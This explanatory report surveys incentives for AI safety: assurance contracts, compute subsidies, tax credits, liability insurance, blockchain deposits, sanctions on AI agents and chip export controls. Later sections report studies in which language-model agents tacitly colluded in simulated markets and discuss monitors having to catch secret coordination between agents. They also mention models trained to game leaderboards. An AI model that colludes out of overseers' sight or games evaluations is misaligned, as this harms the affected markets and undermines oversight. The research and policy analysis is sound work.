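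In the ten-developer example, a contribution costs 10 and is worth 4 to every developer. Suppose the pledges bind only if all ten sign. A developer that signs gets 30 if the other nine also sign and 0 if they don't, while one that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is never worse than refusing, so no one needs to fine developers to get them to sign.

However, requiring ten signatures gives every developer a veto. If each independently has a 95% chance of signing, perhaps because its board may misjudge its interests, all ten sign only 60% of the time. At least eight would sign 99% of the time, so a threshold of eight looks more reliable, but it also changes each developer's incentives.

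| Other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 22 | 0 |
| 8 | 26 | 32 |
| 9 | 30 | 36 |

A developer that expects at least eight others to sign would rather refuse and benefit for free. If each of the other nine signs with a probability of 95%, a developer loses about 4 on average by signing, so developers would not keep signing at that rate. The likely result is eight signatories and two free riders, after developers spend a good deal of time waiting to see who will sign.

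In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed improving the contract by having the organiser promise a small payment to everyone who signs if it fails for lack of signatures. With a payment of 1 and a threshold of ten, signing is strictly better than refusing, whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, all ten sign and the organiser pays nothing.

An assurance contract gets developers to join, but it does not make them comply. Once the contract binds, each developer still saves 6 by secretly breaking it. Signatories could put down deposits that they forfeit for a violation, possibly through smart contracts, but someone would still have to detect the violation. Assurance contracts therefore work better for raising money than for securing restraint, because a fund's managers can see whether a payment has arrived, while verifying a pause requires inspectors.

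### Cheaper compute for some developers

Frontier developers all need compute, so whoever influences its price can influence safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) asked whether a government or cloud company could make a race safer by charging developers different prices for compute. In their model, each developer divides its compute between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

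The effect of changing the price of compute for everyone depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Suppose performance and safety both improve with the square root of the compute used for them, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Compute then becomes cheaper, and the developer doubles the amount it uses for each. If better performance makes safety only slightly harder (*θ* = 0.5 in the model), the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 91.5%. If it makes safety much harder (*θ* = 1.5), the chance falls to 88.3%.

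A large enough discount for only one developer makes disaster as unlikely as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller discount may just intensify the race.

Giving the discount to the more careful developer makes disaster less likely when only the winner can cause one and the favoured developer thinks safety is *much* harder to achieve than its rival does. If their views differ only somewhat, the discount often makes disaster more likely. If "careful" instead means that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to help its less careful rival, which gives up much more safety under pressure and so has more to gain from relief. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so there may be exceptions.

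In practice, a government cannot see what a developer believes about safety, and every developer would claim to be the careful one. A government that offered a discount large enough to end the race would also be choosing its winner, which a rival state would hardly accept. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later research examine discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. That looks like the better policy, because inspectors can check safety measures.

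### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

Compute discounts need someone to pay for them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary scheme that would pay for itself. A *Pigouvian* tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they impose on others. The scheme has five steps:

1. A matchmaker finds two developers that could profit by sharing computing power, data or compatible technical discoveries.
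2. It arranges and monitors the deal, which raises the value of both companies.
3. It charges a fee equal to the extra expected damage from the faster progress that the deal causes.
4. It spends the fees on alignment research.
5. The research makes deployment safer, until competition no longer pushes companies to deploy systems whose expected harm exceeds their benefit.

The last step builds on a 2025 model by D. Tan, which describes a "suicide region" where companies race to deploy even though they expect a net loss. Suppose development costs 1, the company that comes second gets 20% of the market, a disaster costs 10, and deployment has an 80% chance of being safe. A company will then rush to deploy once the market is worth about 2.1, because waiting would give its rival the lead, but deployment is worth the risk only if the market is worth more than 4.7. The suicide region lies between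 these two values. It would disappear if research raised the chance of safe deployment to about 97%.

Kapelko assumes that developers want such deals but find them too expensive to arrange without a matchmaker, whose fee is lower. The gain from each deal must also exceed the fee. Kapelko expects large developers to meet this condition easily, but under the fee formula they may not when the danger is great. Suppose a deal adds 10% to the value of two companies worth 3 each, for a gain of 0.6, and loses the world a year of safety research that would have raised the chance of safe deployment by 4 percentage points. If a disaster would cost 10, the right fee is 4% of that, or 0.4, and the companies accept. If a disaster would cost 20, the fee is 0.8 and they refuse. Refusal is the right outcome for that deal, but it leaves the research fund empty when the danger is greatest.

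The matchmaker would exclude companies that used it to meet and then dealt with each other directly. Kapelko thinks this threat would work because there are few frontier developers and each would expect many future deals. The scheme would reach fewer developers than the model implies, because export controls already prevent most cooperation between American and Chinese developers, and a government project might ignore the matchmaker.

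The research fund is the weakest part of the scheme. Some of what it pays for as alignment research would also make AI more capable and speed up the race. If a dollar that leaks into capability work does as much harm as a dollar of pure safety work does good, the fund helps only when less than half of its money leaks. If the leaked dollar does three times as much harm, the limit is a quarter. Kapelko proves that arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work above this limit. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage makes a sufficiently large fund counterproductive.

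Kapelko would pay only for projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capability, but concedes that nobody has a settled test for interpretability research. A matchmaker would also have to speed up AI first and make it safer only later, which is a bad order if a sudden breakthrough could come in between.

### Tax credits, procurement and prestige

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for more familiar incentives, on the grounds that Washington has little appetite for mandates. The proposal includes:

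- a tax credit for companies that do safety research;
- a credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, for example 10% of what they pay per unit of text;
- priority in government procurement and faster security clearances for developers that lead on safety;
- patents on safety methods, with an obligation to license them to everyone at a modest price;
- a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods or tools.

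The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent more of it. Arbel thinks AI developers also have the money but spend too little of it on safety, and points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured and gave it 1% to 2%. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), the underlying law review article, also proposes a penalty that would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

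The customer credit reaches furthest because it can also influence foreign developers. A foreign developer pays no American tax on its research, but it would lose American customers if only its competitors' services qualified. Arbel compares this to tax advantages for efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. The credit would not affect a company that sells little in America or someone who downloads an open-weight model for free.

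The evidence that prestige works as an incentive is weaker than Arbel suggests. Workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but workplaces that were already safe are the most likely to apply. Arbel also says prestige is hard to fake, but a developer can train a model to do well on the tests behind a public leaderboard. A medal would still be worth trying because it costs almost nothing.

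### What existing funds and prizes pay

Governments, companies and charities already fund safety research outside the leading developers. The table lists some of the larger programmes active in 2025 and 2026.

| Programme | Main funders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute | Governments, companies and charities | £15 million in July 2025; £27 million by February 2026 |
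| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | A private foundation, now called Coefficient Giving | About $40 million planned |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme | A private foundation | $10 million for 27 projects in 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charities | Just over $10 million at its launch in 2023 |

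Together these come to roughly $100 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that OpenAI alone spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, or about half a day of that spending. Larger sums are now going into evaluation, such as METR's $71 million.

Prizes are even smaller. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, awarded $250,000 for new ways to measure safety. OpenAI offered $25,000 that year to anyone who found a single prompt that defeated the biological safeguards of one of its models. The American defence research agency DARPA paid $8.5 million to three teams whose AI systems found and repaired software flaws, and required the finalists to publish their systems. A prize suits this kind of work because the sponsor pays only for a result that it can check. It suits open-ended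 research less well because researchers have to finance years of work that may win nothing.

*Matched funding* makes a sponsor's money go further by tying its payment to someone else's. In the ten-developer example, a developer that contributes 10 gets 4 back. If a fund adds another 10, the developer gets 8, still 2 short. The fund must add 15 for the developer to break even, or it could achieve the same result by refunding 6 of the original 10. Either way, the fund supplies 60% of the total, so the usual one-for-one match would be too small here unless the developer also gained something else, such as a better reputation.

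### Whether subsidies buy extra safety

A subsidy may pay companies for work they would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety, and a 20% tax credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government gives up $22 million in tax to get $10 million of additional work. If the credit covers only spending above the previous $100 million, the same increase costs the government $2 million. The narrower credit is better value, although a company that expected it might cut its safety budget beforehand to lower the starting point. A tax credit is also worth little to a loss-making developer that owes no tax, unless the government pays the credit in cash.

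Companies may also claim the credit for capability work. Arbel replies that developers already spend as much as they usefully can on capability, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. This answers only part of the objection, because a company can relabel an existing project without an elaborate scheme. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose independent audits of companies' claims, but auditors would find it as hard as everyone else does to tell safety work from capability work.

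Subsidies look most useful for safety measures that are easy to recognise and that companies otherwise have little reason to provide, such as access for outside evaluators or secure storage for model weights. Grants to independent researchers also have an advantage, because a university is less likely than a developer to do the work without the money.

### Companies worth less than the harm they could cause

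Liability law puts a price on danger without requiring the government to judge research projects. A company that must pay for the harm it causes should be willing to spend money to prevent it. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when a court could award damages far larger than its assets.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. A safety programme costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year, which is more than it costs.

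| Company's assets | Most it could lose | Expected loss the programme prevents for the company | Worth $60 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $60 million | Break-even |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |

Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the company with $5 billion must insure the full $20 billion, a premium equal to the expected damage would be $200 million without the programme and $100 million with it. The company would then save $100 million in premiums by spending $60 million. But the insurer must be able to check whether the programme exists, and the cover must be large. With only $2 billion of insurance on top of its own $5 billion, the company would save just $35 million from the programme and still skip it.

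There is good evidence that insurance requirements can work. When Texas tightened its requirement for oil and gas producers, Judson Boomhower (2019) found that small firms produced less and caused much less environmental damage, while most large firms hardly changed. This is what one would expect if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage.

It is less clear how many AI developers resemble those small firms. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examined which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using 2025 figures, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors agreeing to put in more money. Trout had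 expected limited assets to be the industry's main problem but decided that they were not. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because the race for market share influences them more.

### Insurers as monitors

Insurance could make a well-funded developer more careful too, if the insurer does more than pay claims. An insurer that would lose $2 billion in an accident has a reason to find out how likely one is. It can inspect a developer, charge more for weak safeguards, refuse cover until the developer fixes them, and pay for research that would help all its customers. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password.

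Insurance can also make a company careless because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The insurer's monitoring has to do more good than this carelessness does harm, and it may not. An insurer that spends money on making a developer safer can lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Insurers may also find it easier to help a company avoid liability than to prevent the harm. Where courts ask only whether a company followed normal industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry has a reason to keep that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers *strict liability*, under which the company pays for the harm however careful it was.

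He compares two versions of compulsory insurance:

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophes | Insurers may exclude them | Insurers must cover named kinds, such as biological attacks |
| Own insurance subsidiary | Allowed | Not enough |
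| Likely result | Little change in behaviour | One specialised insurer with a strong reason to monitor |

Without the ban on relying on a subsidiary, Google or Microsoft could insure itself and learn nothing from an outsider. Trout would like the developers to own the specialised insurer jointly, as a *mutual*. If they failed to create one, the government would force ordinary insurers to provide the cover together.

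American nuclear power shows how joint insurance can make competitors watch one another. Each plant buys about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors must also contribute, up to a total of more than $16 billion. The industry also created its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A similar insurance rule for AI would give Google a financial reason to worry about OpenAI's testing, which the White House accord did not do. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, are racing each other for a large prize, and one could use its knowledge of a rival's weaknesses to get ahead.

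An insurer's influence is also limited because a government can require insurance only from developers that operate or sell in its territory, and an insurer can influence an open-weight model only before its release.

### What insurers cover now

Most existing insurance policies don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it sits unpriced inside policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability. Policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A company with silent cover pays the same premium whether its AI is safe or not, so the cover weakens its incentive to be careful.

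Insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers' preparations to do so. That month, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions already in force, and no replacement cover among the standard policies that American states regulate. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability insurance, and most customers had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

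An exclusion restores some of the incentive for safety, because the company has to pay for its own accidents again. But it also means the insurer no longer monitors the company, and it leaves victims with nothing to collect if the company goes bankrupt. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they shared incident data and agreed on standards. The group represents an industry that would profit from this, though it also includes university researchers and AI company staff.

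### Why rare catastrophes are hard to price

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) assesses AI risks with tests that insurers have used since the 1980s. These include whether losses are accidental, possible to assess and limited in size, and whether both sides can accept the premium. A catastrophe caused by AI does badly on most of these tests.

Experience is a poor guide to the probability of rare events. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A fair yearly premium would be $20 million under the first estimate and $2 million under the second. Ten years without an accident would do little to show which was right, because the chance of such a record is 90% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. The AI models would also have changed completely by then. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI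 agent can complete alone doubles about every four months.

Insurers also depend on losses happening separately. A thousand policies of $10 million, each with a 1% chance of a claim, produce about $100 million of claims in a typical year. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw can affect them all, the average stays the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion at once. This danger is real because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments.

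Premiums are high because of the uncertainty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout. Insurers told Trout that catastrophic AI cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10%, and that probably no one would sell cover above $500 million. He therefore thinks the strong mandate would need a new kind of insurer.

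Insurers have some record of coping with disasters they expected. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and handled COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI could easily cause more losses that insurers don't foresee, so their good record on cyberattacks is only modestly reassuring.

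For losses too large for ordinary insurers, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by developers, government guarantees and *catastrophe bonds*, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. No insurance can cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Developers would still need to pay for a government guarantee, because they have less reason to prevent the largest losses if taxpayers cover them for free. A fee that rises with a developer's risk would work like a tax on that risk and could fund safety research.

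## Smart contracts and penalties for AI agents

Fines, subsidies and insurance depend on a court or government that can make the parties pay. An American and a Chinese developer share no such authority. They could instead deposit money in a *smart contract*, a program that holds deposits and pays them out by rules fixed in advance. It runs on a *blockchain*, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can alter it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies what such programs could do for public goods. Nobody can change the contracts in the paper once they are deployed, so a promise written into one is as reliable as the network's cryptography.

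### Promises to match what others give

An assurance contract commits a party to contribute on one condition, that enough others sign. A *reaction function* is a more detailed promise that states how much a party will contribute for every combination of contributions by the others. Each party writes its reaction function into a smart contract and deposits the most it might have to pay. A coordinating contract then finds a set of contributions that satisfies every promise, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits.

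Gudmundsson and Hougaard apply this to a game with *n* players, in which each unit contributed returns *λ* to every player. They assume *λ* is between 1/*n* and 1, so a contribution raises the group's total payoff but lowers the giver's own. They looked for promises to give no less when others give more that also meet two requirements. If the others all follow a common rule, the promise must earn a player at least as much as following that rule would. The player must also respond the same way to situations that are equivalent for its own payoff. They proved that the only such promises are to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded up or down to a whole number.

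Rounding down is what discourages free riding. Take Fehr and Gächter's game, with four players, 20 tokens each and *λ* = 0.4.

| One player gives | The other three promise to | Each of the three gives | The first player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Match the average, rounded down | 20 | 32 |
| 19 | Match the average, rounded down | 19 | 31.4 |
| 0 | Match the average, rounded down | 0 | 20 |
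| 19 | Match the average, rounded up | 20 | 32.6 |
| 0 | Give 20 whatever happens | 20 | 44 |

In the third row, three players each start at 20, but the average among the others is 13.3 for each of them, so they owe only 13. That lowers the average again, and their contributions fall to 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The contract calculates this before any money moves. Each token the first player withholds makes the other three withhold one as well, so the first player saves 1 token and loses 1.6. If the others round up, a player can give slightly less than they do and come out ahead.

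These are mathematical results, and the supporting evidence comes from a simulation without human players. Gudmundsson and Hougaard started with 500 copies of a rule that never contributes and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with variations on the best. After 15 billion games, the surviving rules were close to the average rounded down, at least when the other players gave a lot.

The proof also assumes that players expect the best outcome consistent with their promises. If all four promise to match the average, they also keep their promises when everyone contributes zero, so somebody must program the coordinating contract to choose the highest contributions that keep the promises. With four or more players and no restrictions on what they may promise, reaction functions can sustain any outcome, including terrible ones.

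Developers that refuse to take part are a larger problem for AI. In the ten-developer example, each developer either contributes or doesn't, so rounding down means each contributes only if all nine others do. Any one developer could then block the scheme, as it could under an assurance contract that needed all ten signatures. The coordinating contract could average over its members only, but outsiders could then free ride again.

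### Deposits that validators can lose

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, offers field evidence on forfeitable deposits, which it has used since 2020. Its *validators* deposit the network's currency, ether (ETH), and earn rewards for proposing blocks of transactions and voting on which blocks to accept. A validator that contradicts itself loses part of its deposit and is removed from the network, a penalty called *slashing*. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* lists three offences: proposing two blocks for the same time slot, voting for two rival blocks, and casting a vote that would in effect rewrite history.

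Validators digitally sign every proposal and vote, so two conflicting messages are enough to prove an offence. According to *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021), other validators check the proof, and the validator that submitted it receives a reward. The reward overcomes the second-order free-rider problem by paying for enforcement. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) gives the standard such rules aim for: after a safety failure, a cryptographic proof identifies at least a minimum number of violators and almost never an honest validator. If inspectors in the ten-developer example could meet this standard and caught every cheat, a fine just above 6 would be enough.

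The penalty also depends on how many others offend at about the same time. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook, explains that the network adds up the deposits of validators slashed in the 18 days before and after an offence. The penalty is small for an isolated mistake and reaches the maximum for a mass violation that looks like an attack. eth2book also notes that the network destroys the money instead of sharing it among the other validators.

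Slashing is rare on Ethereum. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases up to May 2023, 81% of which were detected within ten slots (two minutes). By February 2024, Consensys, which runs validators, counted 414 and knew of none that were deliberate. In September 2025 the network slashed 39 validators in one episode, which AMBCrypto attributes to operator mistakes such as running duplicate setups that signed twice. CryptoNewz (2025) reports that the total was still below 500, out of more than 1.2 million validators. One of the 39 had 2,020 ETH at stake and lost about 0.3 ETH ($1,300).

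This record shows that software can punish provable offences quickly and without a court. It is weaker evidence that the penalty deters attacks, because the known offenders were careless and nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Validators also have another reason not to attack, since they own ether that would lose value if an attack succeeded.

Two theoretical papers point to further limits. *STAKESURE* (2024) models validators who take a bribe to attack the network. They lose their deposits if the attack fails but keep them if it succeeds, because the attackers' version of the record then prevails. A deposit would be useless against an AI developer whose violation gave it control of the system holding the money. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) adds that heavier slashing makes existing validators more careful but discourages honest newcomers, who fear losing money by accident.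 Larger fines created the same conflict between the compliance and participation conditions among the ten developers.

### Facts, identities and money outside the network

Ethereum's three slashing offences consist entirely of signed messages on the network, so its penalties do not cover other harm, such as theft. Harrison (2026), in *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*, reports that the company MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators after a security incident. Slashing offers no remedy for the theft.

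Most safety contributions also happen outside any network, so a smart contract cannot check whether a developer tested a model properly or paused a training run. A person or service, which blockchain developers call an *oracle*, has to report such facts. An embedded evaluator could fill this role, but the penalty would be only as accurate as the evaluator, and a developer with billions at stake would have a strong reason to bribe or pressure it.

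Several evaluators would be harder to corrupt than one. If each detects 60% of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of honest developers, a majority of three would detect 65% and wrongly accuse 3%. These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, which is unlikely if all three rely on documents the developer selected.

A smart contract also identifies participants only by their accounts, and one person or company can open many. Ethereum handles this by giving votes in proportion to deposits, so a validator gains no votes by splitting its deposit. This system would suit a safety agreement badly because it would favour the richest developers. Giving each account one vote would let a developer gain votes by opening more accounts. A developer could also post a deposit through one subsidiary and do its dangerous work in another, unless someone checked who owned both.

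The deposits would have to be very large. In the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, skipping six months of testing gained about $1.25 billion. With a 30% chance of detection and no false positives, the deposit would have to exceed $4.2 billion. If the company could earn 5% on that money elsewhere, locking it up would cost more than $200 million a year. The most that can count towards one Ethereum validator's deposit is 2,048 ETH (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). At the price implied by MetaMask's figures, this is about $5.5 million, or an hour of the developer's revenue.

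States are even less likely to post a deposit large enough to bind them. A government that expects advanced AI to decide its military position would be unlikely to give up that advantage to save a few billion dollars, and it would be reluctant to put a larger sum beyond its control. Smart contracts look more useful for modest promises between companies, such as paying into a joint research fund.

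### Making violations unprofitable for AI agents

Companies increasingly let AI agents trade and negotiate for them, and software can penalise the agents directly. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes such penalties because training may fail to give an agent the goals its developer intended. The penalties are meant to make violations unprofitable whatever the agent's goals are.

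One proposed system subtracts a sanction *S* from the payoff of any agent that breaks the rules. If *S* is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking them, no agent benefits from doing so alone. A public document lists the possible standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the events that move an agent between them. One program checks public records for violations and another applies the sanctions. Agents that behave well can return to active standing.

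The formula has no term for violations that go undetected. In the ten-developer example, a sanction just above 6 would satisfy the formula, but the inspectors' errors raised the necessary fine to more than 30. It is also unclear how anyone would calculate the largest possible gain, since the proposal's premise is that developers may not know what their agents want. An agent that does not care about money will ignore a fine. Suspension is more robust because it stops the agent from acting, provided the agent cannot evade it or return under a new name.

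Pierucci and colleagues argue that their approach also makes large groups of agents easier to check. Testing 100 agents in pairs means examining 4,950 combinations, whereas inspectors need to verify the rules only once. Much of the difficulty remains, however, because the monitor must still notice when two agents coordinate secretly.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) models escalating sanctions, in the spirit of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They serve one year each in prison if both cooperate and two each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector serves none and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does. The model adds a penalty of *λ* years (a different *λ* from the one above) for each of the defector's past defections, so cooperation becomes the better choice once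 the total penalty exceeds one year.

With *λ* = 0.4, a player who thinks only about the current round defects three times and then stops, because a fourth defection would carry an extra penalty of 1.2 years. Harré expects agents that plan ahead to stop sooner. The first offence carries no extra penalty, so the model, like Ostrom's approach, is weak when a single violation could be catastrophic. False positives also accumulate. If a monitor wrongly records an offence in 10% of rounds, an honest agent will have three on its record after about 30 rounds. Harré suggests letting old offences fade, which would help. The model is a worked example and includes no data on real agents.

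### Tests on language models

In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can collude without exchanging messages by dividing the goods between them. The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times across six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% with monitoring and sanctions. A written ban on collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

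That large effect suggests that enforcement matters more than a stated rule. But the monitor could see both firms' market results, which is much easier than detecting a hidden training run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention attribution and changing identities as open problems.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used a language model to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 two-player scenarios, including arms races and decisions about whether to delay an unsafe product. They then tested 15 models by having two copies of the same model each make one choice per scenario. Across all 15, the pairs reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time.

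The researchers then tried five mechanisms on six of the models. Without help, these six had reached the best outcome 62% of the time. The researchers also measured how often the pair's choices formed an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by switching alone.

| Mechanism | What the prompt tells each model | Best outcome, change in points | Equilibrium, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
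| Mediator | A trusted mediator recommends the action that is best for the pair | +31 | −2 |
| Penalties | Both sides have signed a contract that penalises any other action | Between +3 and +31 | −2 |
| Payments | The other side will pay for that action | Between +3 and +31 | −5 |
| Messages | The other side says it will do its part | Between +3 and +31 | +8 |
| Contracts | The other side has legally bound itself to do its part | +3 | +10 |

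The averages don't show that contracts and messages increased crashes in games of Chicken, where each side does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. A model that believes its rival must swerve does best by going straight, and the prompts told both models the same thing. A working smart contract would have actually bound the rival. Even so, an unconditional promise invites exploitation, as happened to the three players who always gave 20 tokens.

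These results are weak evidence about real sanctions because each mechanism was only a few sentences added to the prompt. Nobody deducted anything from a model that broke its contract. The mediator may have succeeded partly because the models obeyed its prompt, which told each one which action to take. Average gains varied by model, from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

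When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numerical payoffs to the benchmark's stories, 14 models reached the best outcome 10.6 points less often in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game Harré used. Without any story, the models usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stating the exact penalty for each violation might likewise lead an agent to break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

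## Export controls and chip location checks: access as reward, denial as penalty

A developer can refuse to put a deposit into a smart contract, but it needs advanced chips to train a frontier model. A government that controls the supply can reward a foreign developer by letting it buy chips, or penalise it by cutting it off. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions may be a heavier penalty for a Chinese developer than any fine, but it cannot escape them by making its models safer.

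### Why chips give governments leverage

Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print their finest patterns.

Buying as many chips as a frontier developer needs is also expensive. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 H100s for three months. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost almost $1 billion.

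Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne and draws about 120 kilowatts. Chips are also harder to copy than a model's weights, because making them requires a factory, while anyone who obtains the weights can copy them in minutes. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a pause in frontier development without controlling the chip supply chain.

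Denying a developer new chips works slowly because the developer keeps the ones it already has. Suppose it starts level with its rivals, and they double their computing power every year while it buys nothing. The developer will have half as much computing power as they do after one year and a quarter after two. A developer that sees a ban coming can also stockpile chips.

### What the United States restricts

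The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its rules still apply after a foreign buyer resells the chips.

Access to chips is a useful reward only if the buyer's own government allows the purchase. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, from the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS then approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July and that both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade.

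Chinese companies that cannot legally buy leading chips have often been able to rent time on them in other countries (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). A new rule addresses this by restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

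Congress may go further. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December. The bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted when the article appeared. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures a few days earlier, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

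### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

The United States and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the other signatories as the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join a week later.

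Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories agreed to do:

- use a common framework to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure;
- enforce their own national protections for these more strongly;
- reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers;
- cooperate through five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

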